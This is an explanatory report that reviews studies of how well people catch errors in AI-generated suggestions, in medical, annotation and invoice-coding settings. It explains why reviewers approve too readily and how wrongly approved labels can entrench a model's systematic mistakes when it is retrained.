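Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to ordinary approval work, in which doctors check a draft and send it. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington saw 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers looked at whether the doctors' edits removed them before the replies were "sent".

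According to the medical reference service epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error, a detection rate of 25% to 35%. This is well below the 50% assumed in the invoice example. The rate was similar for all four errors, so one unusually obscure mistake can't account for it. But four errors are a small sample of what can go wrong in a medical message, and the doctors weren't replying to real patients. They might read more carefully when a patient could be harmed, or less carefully at the end of a long day with nobody observing.

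An earlier experiment produced even lower figures. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer (reviewed in Sánchez 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, and 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was right about 20% of the time, the middle group 25% and the most experienced group 45%.

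The suggestions may not have caused the whole drop. Every mammogram had one, so nobody knows how the same radiologists would have rated those 12 images unaided, and some of the images may have been harder than the rest. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments in general as grounds for further study and gives more weight to trials in real clinics. Still, the mammography result has held up reasonably well as an early warning. Qazi and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind with written cases and a different type of AI.

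### Does experience protect?

When the suggestion was wrong in the mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a stronger pattern in brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries) in 20 cases, with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had flagged something harmless. The table shows the number of readings, out of 30 per group, in which readers called such a scan unremarkable.

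| Readers' experience | Without AI | With a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 |
| Moderate | 18 | 14 |
| Very experienced | 19 | 19 |

All three groups were about equally good at this without AI, so they differed in how they responded to the flag. But the three groups had only nine readers in total, so the "very experienced" group was small, and other very experienced readers might behave differently.

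Experienced data scientists also seem to check more. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. People who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the problem into parts and examined what the agent had done, and they finished less of the test as a result. Paying or judging reviewers by volume would therefore penalise the people whose approvals are most valuable.

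In Anthropic's trial, by contrast, IT之家 reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and lower trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. With only 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit of experience. Experience may also help less on this kind of task. A radiologist who has seen thousands of healthy arteries can recognise a harmless one and reject the flag, but an analyst who knows that two methods are both respectable has no similar reason to reject either. A newcomer to farming has little basis for preferring one measure of productivity.

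This suggests that expertise helps reviewers catch wrong suggestions mainly when it gives them their own answer to compare with the AI's. If so, a job title is a poor guide to who will catch mistakes. A senior accountant with a new client may know the tax rules well but not know which account that client uses for software subscriptions, while a junior clerk who has coded the client's invoices for a year would spot the wrong account at once.

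Knowledge about AI is a different kind of expertise, and there is little evidence that it reduces over-reliance. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had all taken the 20-hour course on language models, but faulty advice still misled many of them. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it's unclear whether the course helped.

### When reviewers correct suggestions or benefit from them

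Researchers who study text annotation have long worried that suggested labels would bias the people who check them, but have often found less bias than they feared. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, cite three earlier studies in which expert annotators showed no measurable bias. Their own study tested 21 social science students without such expertise. The students sorted German tweets by whether each one mentioned a government measure against Covid-19 and, if so, whether it supported, opposed or merely commented on the measure.

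One group of seven students worked without suggestions. A second saw suggestions from a model trained on expert-labelled tweets, and a third saw suggestions from a model that also learned from each student's own answers. All the students labelled 60 control tweets whose correct labels the experts had agreed on. The students without suggestions got 71% right, compared with 91% in the second group and 83% in the third.

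The second group of students accepted 73% of suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, and the third group accepted 68% and 69%. The students made hundreds of corrections, many to tweets that contained the word "measures" but had nothing to do with government policy. One such tweet joked that a Hamburg bar had taken the extraordinary measure of fitting a door lock that worked. Acceptance should have risen between the rounds if growing trust in the model had made the students lazy, but it barely changed.

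The accuracy figures, however, don't show how many bad suggestions the students would catch, because too few of the suggestions on the control tweets were wrong. They show only that students benefit from good suggestions. On the control tweets, 97% of the second group's suggestions and 94% of the third group's were correct. The model probably did so well because these tweets came from the same 200 that the researchers had used to develop it. On tweets it had not trained on, it was right only 68% of the time. The corrections prove that students caught some errors on the other tweets, but nobody counted the errors they missed.

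One student averaged less than a second per tweet and accepted almost every suggestion. Everyone else averaged at least seven seconds. The researchers removed this student's labels from the dataset.

Some larger medical studies found that people did better with AI. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, in which radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Using AI also cut reading work by 44% without lowering specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found a precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients when software marked suspicious tissue during the procedure, compared with 40.4% without it.

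These are better measures of what patients gain than any experiment with planted mistakes, but they don't show how well doctors catch the AI's errors, because a team can do well overall simply by following a system that is nearly always right. For example, a clerk who approved every code from a 98% accurate model would leave errors in 2% of the confirmed labels, while the clerk in the earlier invoice example, who caught half the errors of a 90% accurate model, left errors in 5.5%.

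*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with a language model. The researchers also examined what happened when the physician and the model disagreed, and whether the physician thought a source the model cited supported its answer.

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
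| Physician was wrong, model right: physician adopted the right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right, model wrong: physician kept the right answer | 92% | 35% |

Physicians were far more willing to accept advice that came with a convincing citation, whether or not the advice was right. Whether this is good overall depends on q, the share of disagreements between physician and model in which the model is right, counting only those in which one of them is right. Physicians end up with the right answer in 0.34q + 0.92(1 − q) of these disagreements without a supporting citation, and in 0.77q + 0.35(1 − q) with one. The second figure is larger when q is above 0.57. So if the citation caused the difference, it would help physicians whose model is right more often than that and hurt those whose model is right less often.

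The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and a doctor who already finds an answer plausible may be quicker to see support for it. Some of the pattern could therefore reflect the physicians' readiness to agree.

Experts can also accept too little of what AI suggests. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%, so many physicians must have seen, or could have asked for, better answers than the ones they gave. In a later trial by Goh's team, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care and took longer over them, which suggests they weren't clicking through suggestions without reading them.

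Two pathology studies found little harm from wrong advice. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and pathologists lost accuracy by adopting its wrong answer in only 12. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) puts automation bias "in its purest form" at about 7% and concludes that it wasn't the main bias affecting decisions made with AI.

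Evidence from working clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by physicians who didn't. A program trained to tell the two apart did little better than guessing, and the notes showed no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers regard this as compelling evidence that physicians weren't simply adopting what the chatbot generated. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but occasional copying would be hard to detect in the notes if the chatbot and the physician would usually have reached the same conclusion anyway.

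### Why the rates can't be averaged

As the table shows, a single figure combining these results for how often experts approve bad suggestions would be meaningless.

| Study | Suggestions that were wrong | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues, faulty-advice group | 50% | Correct leading diagnoses in all six cases | 76%, against 91% with sound advice |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | About 20% to 45%, by experience |
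| Biro and colleagues | 22% | Doctors who failed to fix a given error | 65% to 75% |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | 2.3% | Diagnoses made worse by adopting a wrong suggestion | 0.2% of all diagnoses |
| Herdağdelen and colleagues | None by design | Agreement with a randomly chosen preference | 86% |

The lung pathology result looks tiny partly because its denominator includes thousands of diagnoses in which the AI was right, so there was no error to adopt. The 12 diagnoses counted as harm are 0.2% of the total but 10% of the 120 in which the AI was wrong. The 10% still isn't comparable with the 65% to 75% for patient messages, because it leaves out pathologists who would have been wrong without AI. The pathology researchers counted a case as harm only if accuracy fell with AI, whereas Biro and colleagues counted every error that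 stayed in a reply, whatever the doctor would have written alone.

Definitions differ even among studies that use the term "automation bias". *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, which tested trainee doctors on breast imaging, counts a response as automation bias only if it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. A doctor who sensed the suggestion was wrong but gave a different wrong answer would not meet that definition. The patient-message study counted an inadequate correction as a failure. Accepting a wrong suggestion and correcting it badly both produce a wrong training label, but they call for different remedies.

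Any result that covers all cases also depends on the share of suggestions that are wrong. The least experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. With 30% of suggestions wrong, their overall accuracy would be 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20, or 62%. If only 2.3% were wrong, as in the pathology trial, and they behaved the same way, it would be almost 79%. Their behaviour might also change, since someone who sees a wrong suggestion every few minutes has more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one a week.

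Detection also depends on the kind of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues found that people checking emissions figures caught garbled numbers far more often than errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. Researchers who plant errors largely determine the detection rate by choosing how visible to make them. A model's natural errors are likely to be harder to catch in one respect, because they tend to occur in cases that also confuse people.

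An organisation that trains on its own approvals needs to know how often its own reviewers catch its own model's errors. Published detection rates vary too widely to use instead. In the example of 1,000 invoices, 7.6% of the confirmed codes would be wrong if reviewers caught only 30% of the errors, as the doctors did with the patient messages, compared with 1.2% if they caught 90%.

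## Why do reviewers approve too readily?

Rejecting a suggestion usually takes more work than approving it, most suggestions are right, and an answer already on the screen tends to look reasonable. Some reviewers trust AI more than others do, and everyone's attention slips. Researchers have tested these causes separately, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Rejecting takes more work

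Beck and colleagues designed their experiment with emissions figures to find out what makes people miss errors. Each of the 2,784 participants checked ten figures, one per table, that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had actually written the suggestions themselves, so they controlled where the errors were. They randomly varied three things:

- whether participants who marked a figure incorrect also had to type the right one
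- whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of the £1.95 that everyone received

They scored only the last seven tables, in which four figures were wrong and three were correct for every participant. They measured accuracy (the share of figures that participants judged correctly), the number of corrections, and the rates of undercorrection and overcorrection.

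Requiring participants to type the right figure, rather than only click, mainly changed which mistakes they made. Those who had to type made fewer corrections, missing more errors but wrongly rejecting fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who only had to click, and this difference disappeared in a regression that accounted for participants' characteristics and time spent.

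Survey researchers have long seen respondents start answering "no" once they notice that a "yes" leads to follow-up questions. Accounting software can create the same temptation to avoid extra work, because a clerk can approve a suggested code with one click but has to search a list of accounts to replace it.

The bonus had no clear effect. It may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or participants may already have been doing their best. Early errors made no clear difference either, perhaps because some participants didn't notice them.

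### Missing an error or letting it through

Lack of effort can't explain all the missed errors. As noted earlier, participants caught most of the garbled values and 77% of the figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that depended on the reporting rules, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. The suggested figure in one table was correct, but only 21% of participants judged it to be. To recognise that, they needed to know that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. The participants were crowdworkers, not experts, and an accountant who specialises in emissions would probably have done much better on these tables.

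*Signal detection theory*, a standard tool in psychology, distinguishes reviewers who can't see an error from reviewers who have become more willing to approve. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. The theory assumes that every suggestion gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. This impression is stronger on average for wrong suggestions, but some wrong suggestions give a weaker impression than some correct ones. The reviewer rejects a suggestion when the impression passes a threshold.

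*Sensitivity* measures how far apart the two groups are for this reviewer, and the *criterion* is where she puts the threshold. Researchers calculate both from the detection rate d and the false rejection rate f:

sensitivity = z(d) − z(f)

criterion = −½ [z(d) + z(f)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.05) is −1.64. (The usual symbol for sensitivity is d′, which is not the detection rate d.) A reviewer with a high criterion needs strong evidence to reject anything.

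The table compares the clerk from the earlier invoice example with two invented colleagues.

| Clerk | Errors caught (d) | Correct codes rejected (f) | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original clerk | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Readier to approve | 30% | 1.5% | 1.64 | 1.35 |
| Less able to see errors | 30% | 13% | 0.60 | 0.82 |

Both colleagues miss 70% of the errors, so a manager has to count false rejections as well to tell them apart. A clerk who has become readier to approve rejects fewer correct codes than one who can't tell right codes from wrong ones. In the emissions experiment, having to type a figure probably raised participants' criterion for rejecting, because it reduced both correct and mistaken rejections. The errors that depended on the reporting rules look more like a problem of sensitivity.

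A high criterion can be sensible. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a reviewer should reject a suggestion only if her impression of it is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong suggestion as from a correct one, where

β = (chance it is correct ÷ chance it is wrong) × (stakes if it is correct ÷ stakes if it is wrong).

The stakes are the value of a right verdict plus the harm of a wrong one. If 90% of codes are correct and the stakes are equal for both groups, β is 9. When the two groups form bell curves of equal width, the best criterion is the natural logarithm of β, divided by sensitivity. For the original clerk, that is 2.20 / 1.64, or 1.34, which is almost the same as the criterion of the colleague who approves more readily.

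That colleague gives about 917 right verdicts on 1,000 invoices, compared with the original clerk's 905. But she confirms 70 wrong codes instead of 50, so 7.3% of the labels she confirms are wrong, compared with 5.5% of the clerk's. A reviewer can therefore be right more often and still produce worse training labels. If missing an error were ten times as bad as rejecting a correct code, the best criterion would be about −0.06. A clerk with the same sensitivity would then catch 81% of the errors and wrongly reject 22% of the correct codes.

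*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of people who receive AI advice. Accepting advice more readily improves their accuracy when the AI is better than they are and can reduce it when they are better than the AI.

### Errors are rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find a target present in 50%, 10% or 1% of images. The share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 16% to 30% as the target became rarer, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that other researchers have since found the effect with driving hazards, airport baggage, mammograms and skin lesions.

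Reviewers of AI suggestions are looking for the wrong ones, and these targets become rarer as the model improves. If reviewers missed errors at the rates Wolfe's participants missed targets, they would miss 160 of the 1,000 errors in 10,000 suggestions from a model that is wrong 10% of the time. If the model were wrong 1% of the time, they would miss 30 of the 100 errors in the same number of suggestions. They would miss a larger share of the better model's errors but let far fewer wrong labels through.

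The low-prevalence effect seems to come mostly from a shift in people's criterion, which is how much evidence they need before reporting a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The criterion shift did not differ reliably between novices and professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport screeners. According to a leading explanation, people also stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything.

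Some of this shift may be an artefact of laboratory methods. Effects tended to be larger in smaller studies, which can happen when researchers publish only striking results. The shift was also larger when participants learned after every image whether they had been right. Such feedback repeatedly shows them that targets are rare, whereas a clerk seldom learns straight away whether an approval was correct. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and cancer cells in which the criterion shifted only with feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and start counting borderline cases as members of the rare category. A clerk who sees few wrong codes might likewise start rejecting some acceptable ones.

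The best evidence from real work comes from breast screening. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers in everyday work than in that session. The rarity of cancer in everyday work is the most likely reason, although radiologists may also concentrate harder in a special session.

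The effect doesn't appear in every study. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment in which even novices did not miss rare targets more often, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Reviewers might notice an obviously wrong invoice code, such as "travel" for a delivery of printer paper, however rarely one occurs, but they are at risk of missing wrong codes that look plausible.

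### The suggestion changes the standard of evidence

Even a reviewer who reads the whole invoice does so with the suggested answer in mind. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested how a recommendation affects how much evidence people ask for. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group had no AI help. Three groups saw a yes-or-no recommendation from GPT-4, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. The researchers chose the AI outputs so that 70% were right.

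All three groups with a recommendation needed less evidence than the group without AI to say that the theme was present. Their criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower, while the criterion of the group that only explored the evidence was not significantly different from that of the group without AI. Sensitivity and overall accuracy were similar across the groups, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the effect. People who knew more about this kind of task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different.

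Among people who saw a recommendation alone or with an explanation, the criterion also fell between the practice rounds and the test. Benk and Miller describe the recommendation as a "moving anchor". Less effort is another possible reason. People who saw only a recommendation took 29 seconds on average to decide, while those who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 49.

This is indirect evidence about approvals, because the participants weren't professionals and a "yes" meant that the theme was present, not that the participant agreed with the AI. The experiment shows that a suggestion can change how much evidence people require without changing how often they are right.

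Reviewers can also anchor on the first suggestion they see or on their own first opinion, rather than on the AI's preferred answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw two AI suggestions often failed to adopt the correct one when it came second, which suggests they anchored on the first. With long texts, some seemed to form a strong opinion on first reading and then override a correct suggestion. A clerk who decides on a code before seeing the AI's may therefore be too slow to change her mind.

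### Attention and trust

Long review sessions probably make people less careful, but the experiments on AI suggestions provide little direct evidence of this. Older research on vigilance found that people watching for brief signals often miss rare ones. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that screening medical images is different because the image stays in view until the reader moves on. An invoice also stays on the screen, so a clerk who notices that her mind has wandered can look again.

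In the emissions experiment, participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest. They may have lost concentration, or they may have learned how to read the tables. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that ten tables may be too few to show fatigue. In the German tweet study, too, acceptance barely changed between the two rounds. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that poor motivation and training can also stop people from noticing signs of a problem, so a missed error late in the day isn't necessarily due to tiredness. (Whether decision times can reveal careless reviewers is a separate question.)

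The evidence that trust matters is better. A week before the emissions task, 1,230 participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with a less favourable view caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, and attitudes predicted performance better than demographics. More than half of the participants hadn't taken the survey, and they performed about as well as those who viewed AI favourably.

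Hiring sceptics might not help an office as much as this suggests. Sceptics rejected more of both the correct and the wrong figures, and four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so a general readiness to reject was useful. If only one suggestion in ten were wrong, the same readiness would lead reviewers to reject many more correct suggestions for each additional error caught. The researchers also did not assign the attitudes at random, so another trait, such as a habit of double-checking, might explain both the scepticism and the better performance.

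### When is it reasonable not to check?

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) questions whether people should spend a lot of time looking for the one chocolate bar in several hundred that an AI might have missed. The answer depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious a missed error is.

Suppose a clerk can either check a code or approve it unread. Checking costs c minutes. The code is wrong with probability 1 − p, a check catches a wrong code with probability q, and a missed error costs L minutes of later work. On average, then, a check saves (1 − p)qL minutes, so it pays when

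(1 − p)qL > c, which is the same as 1 − p > c / (qL).

Suppose a check takes 1 minute (c), catches 80% of wrong suggestions (q), and saves 15 minutes for each one it catches (L). Checking then saves time overall only if more than 1 in 12 suggestions (8.3%) are wrong. Checking 1,000 invoices takes 1,000 minutes and saves 1,200 if 10% are wrong, but only 600 if 5% are. A modest improvement in the model can therefore make it reasonable to stop checking altogether, unless the clerk can tell which invoices are risky. If she can, she should apply the rule separately to each kind of invoice, for example by checking those from new suppliers and approving the monthly phone bill unread.

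The detection rate d that an organisation observes depends on both how often people check and how well they check. A clerk who checks a random half of the invoices and catches 80% of the errors in them (q = 0.8) catches only 40% of all errors. Better training in accounting might raise q, but it wouldn't help her catch errors in the invoices she doesn't open.

The clerk may also lose only part of the time that a missed error wastes. If she loses 3 minutes and the accountant who closes the books loses the other 12, checking saves her time only when more than 42% of the suggestions are wrong. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this conflict mathematically in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worker decides whether to use AI and how carefully to check it by weighing her effort against her stake in the result. She can rationally skip checks that the institution would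 want, even if she has no automation bias. Small differences in how well workers can check may also lead one to verify everything and another nothing.

People seem to weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When participants saw only the AI's answer, they accepted wrong answers more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the AI's proposed path made them accept fewer wrong answers in the largest mazes, where following a path was much easier than finding one. Writing the path out as a list of directions didn't help. When the highlighted path also turned blue after going through a wall, none of the 15 people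 in that group accepted a wrong answer.

Participants in the maze experiment accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them $0.50 instead of $0.01, although money hadn't helped with the emissions figures. This may be because they were paid for every correct answer, while participants in the emissions experiment had to finish in the top 10%. The tasks also differed in that anyone with enough patience can solve a maze, but a bonus can't help people apply a reporting rule they don't understand.

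Reviewers can also decide how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who takes 5 minutes on average to find an error and 10 minutes to repair it, while a missed error loses 600 minutes. Checking then saves time on average if more than 5 / (600 − 10), or 0.85%, of the AI's drafts are wrong. Above that threshold, a worker who knows the error rate checks just long enough to bring it down to 0.85%, so she checks longer when errors are more common. A better model therefore saves her time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until it is good enough for her to stop checking.

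The exact result depends on Lijo's assumptions about how quickly people find errors, but it suggests why better AI might not produce more accurate labels. The result also depends on the worker knowing how often the AI is wrong. In the same model, if at least 8.5% of drafts are wrong and she believes the error rate is a tenth of the true rate, she appears to save 12 minutes per draft but causes a net loss of 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the missed errors. Somebody would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%, and a clerk who stops checking because the AI "is usually right" probably hasn't done that.

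### Approvals that carry no new information

Suppose the invoice model is wrong only 2% of the time. With the same timings as before, checking 1,000 codes takes 1,000 minutes and saves 240, so the clerk is right to approve them all unread. But she would have approved each code whether it was correct or not, so her approval leaves the chance that a code is correct at 98%.

An approval multiplies the odds that a suggestion is correct by (1 − f) / (1 − d). The original clerk, with d = 0.5 and f = 0.05, multiplies them by 1.9. If the model is right 90% of the time, her approval raises the odds from 9:1 to about 17:1, or the probability from 90% to 94.5%. A clerk who approves everything has d = 0 and f = 0, so her approval leaves the odds unchanged. The same is true of a clerk who rejects codes at random, because her d and f are equal.

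With the 90% accurate model, a perfect reviewer's verdicts provide an average of 0.47 bits of information each, compared with about 0.10 for the original clerk's and none for unread approvals. The database still stores each unread approval as a verified label.

The clerk's calculation also leaves out any harm a wrong label does in training. If each wrong label led to another 30 minutes of corrections later, L would rise from 15 to 45 minutes, and checking would save time overall whenever more than 2.8% of suggestions were wrong. Even then, checking every code from a model that is wrong 2% of the time would take more time than it saved, so the firm would need to learn about the model's errors by having someone read a smaller number of invoices.

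## What do wrongly approved suggestions teach the model?

When a reviewer approves a wrong suggestion, the model trains on its own mistake. This is usually worse than an ordinary labelling slip, because slips tend to scatter across many wrong answers, while a model often makes the same mistake on every similar case.

Suppose two offices each label 1,000 invoices for online design tools, which belong under "software", and each gets 600 wrong. In the first office, clerks work unaided and make random errors, so the wrong labels are spread across 99 other accounts, about six to each. "Software" has 400 labels, far more than any other account, so a model trained on them will suggest it. In the second office, a model suggests "marketing" for every invoice and the clerks correct 40% of them. That leaves 600 labels for "marketing" and 400 for "software", so the retrained model suggests "marketing"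 again. Training on ten times as many invoices labeled the same way would increase the first model's confidence in the right account and the second model's confidence in the wrong one.

An early sign of this pattern comes from linguistics. Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, had two annotators label each word in English sentences as a noun, adjective and so on, from scratch or by correcting a program's labels. Working from scratch, the more accurate annotator made mostly random errors. With suggestions from the best program, which labeled 96.4% of words correctly, this annotator's errors became more systematic. The typical error was labeling a past participle as an adjective, which the program also tended to do.

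The evidence is thin because it comes from one person and a handful of words, and because the other annotator confused participles with adjectives even without suggestions. The suggestions also raised the second annotator's accuracy from 94.1% to 97.1% and made both annotators at least three times as fast. Suggestions can therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones worse for training.

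In *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026) trained a model to outline parts of the heart in 500 ultrasound images, deliberately putting errors in the training data. Random errors in the outlines had little effect. Systematic ones, such as always labelling the heart muscle as part of the left ventricle, did more harm, although the model still performed fairly well with moderate amounts of them. The researchers chose these errors, so they weren't mistakes the model already tended to make.

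*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of mistakes in the automatic checks used to train language models, includes a closer match. In one of those studies, researchers trained a model on its own wrong answers to maths problems as if they were right. The more wrong answers they used, the worse the model did, and with nothing but wrong answers it lost 9 points on a standard test. That is a moderate loss for such bad data, but it comes from a single training run, whereas an office that retrains on its approvals repeats the process.

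### One round of retraining

In the example of 1,000 invoices, the model got 100 codes wrong and the clerk caught 50 of them. Suppose 60 of the errors are easy to see and 40 are hard. If the clerk catches 80% of the easy ones (48) and 5% of the hard ones (2), the overall detection rate is still 0.5.

The model receives 48 corrections and 12 wrong approvals for the easy errors, but only 2 corrections and 38 wrong approvals for the hard ones. Retraining could plausibly halve the number of easy errors and leave the number of hard ones unchanged. The table shows the results if this happens in every round, with a new batch of 1,000 similar invoices each time. The clerk still wrongly rejects 5% of correct codes. All these numbers are illustrative assumptions.

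| Rounds of retraining | Easy errors | Hard errors | Model accuracy (p) | Detection rate (d) | Wrong codes among those confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 15 | 40 | 0.945 | 0.25 | 4.4% |
| Many | 0 | 40 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 4.0% |

After one round, the model makes 70 errors and the clerk catches 26 of them (24 easy and 2 hard), so d falls to 0.37. She still catches 80% of the easy errors and 5% of the hard ones. d falls because a larger share of the errors are now hard, though a manager might mistake the drop for carelessness.

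The confirmed labels get better because the model does, but the clerk's review contributes less. At the start, her review cuts the share of wrong codes from 10% to 5.5%. By the end, 4% of the codes are wrong both before and after her review.

A result from reinforcement learning helps explain why progress stops there. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training in which a checker sometimes gives the wrong verdict at random. The key quantity, J, is the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In this report's terms, J is (1 − f) − (1 − d), or d − f. Gupta and Joshi explain that random errors multiply the strength of the training signal by J. When J is positive, the model learns more slowly than it would from a perfect checker. When J is zero, the model drifts, and when J is negative, it learns the wrong thing.

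The clerk's overall J is 0.50 − 0.05, or 0.45. But if she wrongly rejects 5% of correct codes on both kinds of invoice, her J is 0.75 for the easy errors and zero for the hard ones. She is as likely to reject a correct code as a wrong one that is hard to see, so her verdicts can't help the model tell them apart. J also gives equal weight to wrong approvals and wrong rejections, though wrong approvals seem to do more harm. In a programming experiment, models trained with a J of 0.3 scored 16.0 when most of the checker's errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong approvals, compared with 20.8 for error-free checking.

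AI checkers have shown a similar drop in detection rate. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. The checker was the same throughout, so the stronger models' errors must have been harder to catch. Nobody seems to have tracked human reviewers' detection rate over several rounds of retraining the model.

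Overall accuracy can rise while one mistake becomes more common. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) describes an image classifier that trained repeatedly on a growing set of photographs, many of which it had labelled itself. When it supplied 80% of the new labels, its accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points over 90 rounds, but its tendency to label too many photographs as dogs also grew by 0.8 points. When it supplied half the new labels, accuracy rose more and the bias grew less. No one checked the classifier's labels, so the experiment is closest to an office where everyone approves suggestions without reading them. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) likewise warns that when doctors accept suggestions without evaluating them, early training pushes the model towards whatever it already recommends.

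### How far can an imperfect reviewer take a model?

A model that trains on its own unchecked output often gets worse, a problem that researchers call *model collapse*. Approving some outputs and discarding the rest can prevent this, even if the reviewer makes mistakes. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good the reviewer has to be in a simplified setting with two possible answers and unlimited data. A new model trained on the approved answers succeeds if the old model's error rate is below

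(1 − f) / [(1 − f) + (1 − d)].

Above this error rate, approved wrong answers outnumber approved right ones. With no checking, the threshold is 50%. For the original clerk, it is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50), or about 66%. Her model is wrong only 10% of the time, so by this standard her checking is more than good enough, and the new model should become perfect.

It doesn't in the retraining example, because d and f are averages and the clerk's errors aren't spread evenly. For the hard cases, where she accepts 95% of both right and wrong codes, the threshold is 50%. Suppose the hard errors all come from one kind of invoice, such as those for design tools, on which the model's error rate is close to 100%. That is far above the threshold, so the model will keep getting those invoices wrong however many the office processes.

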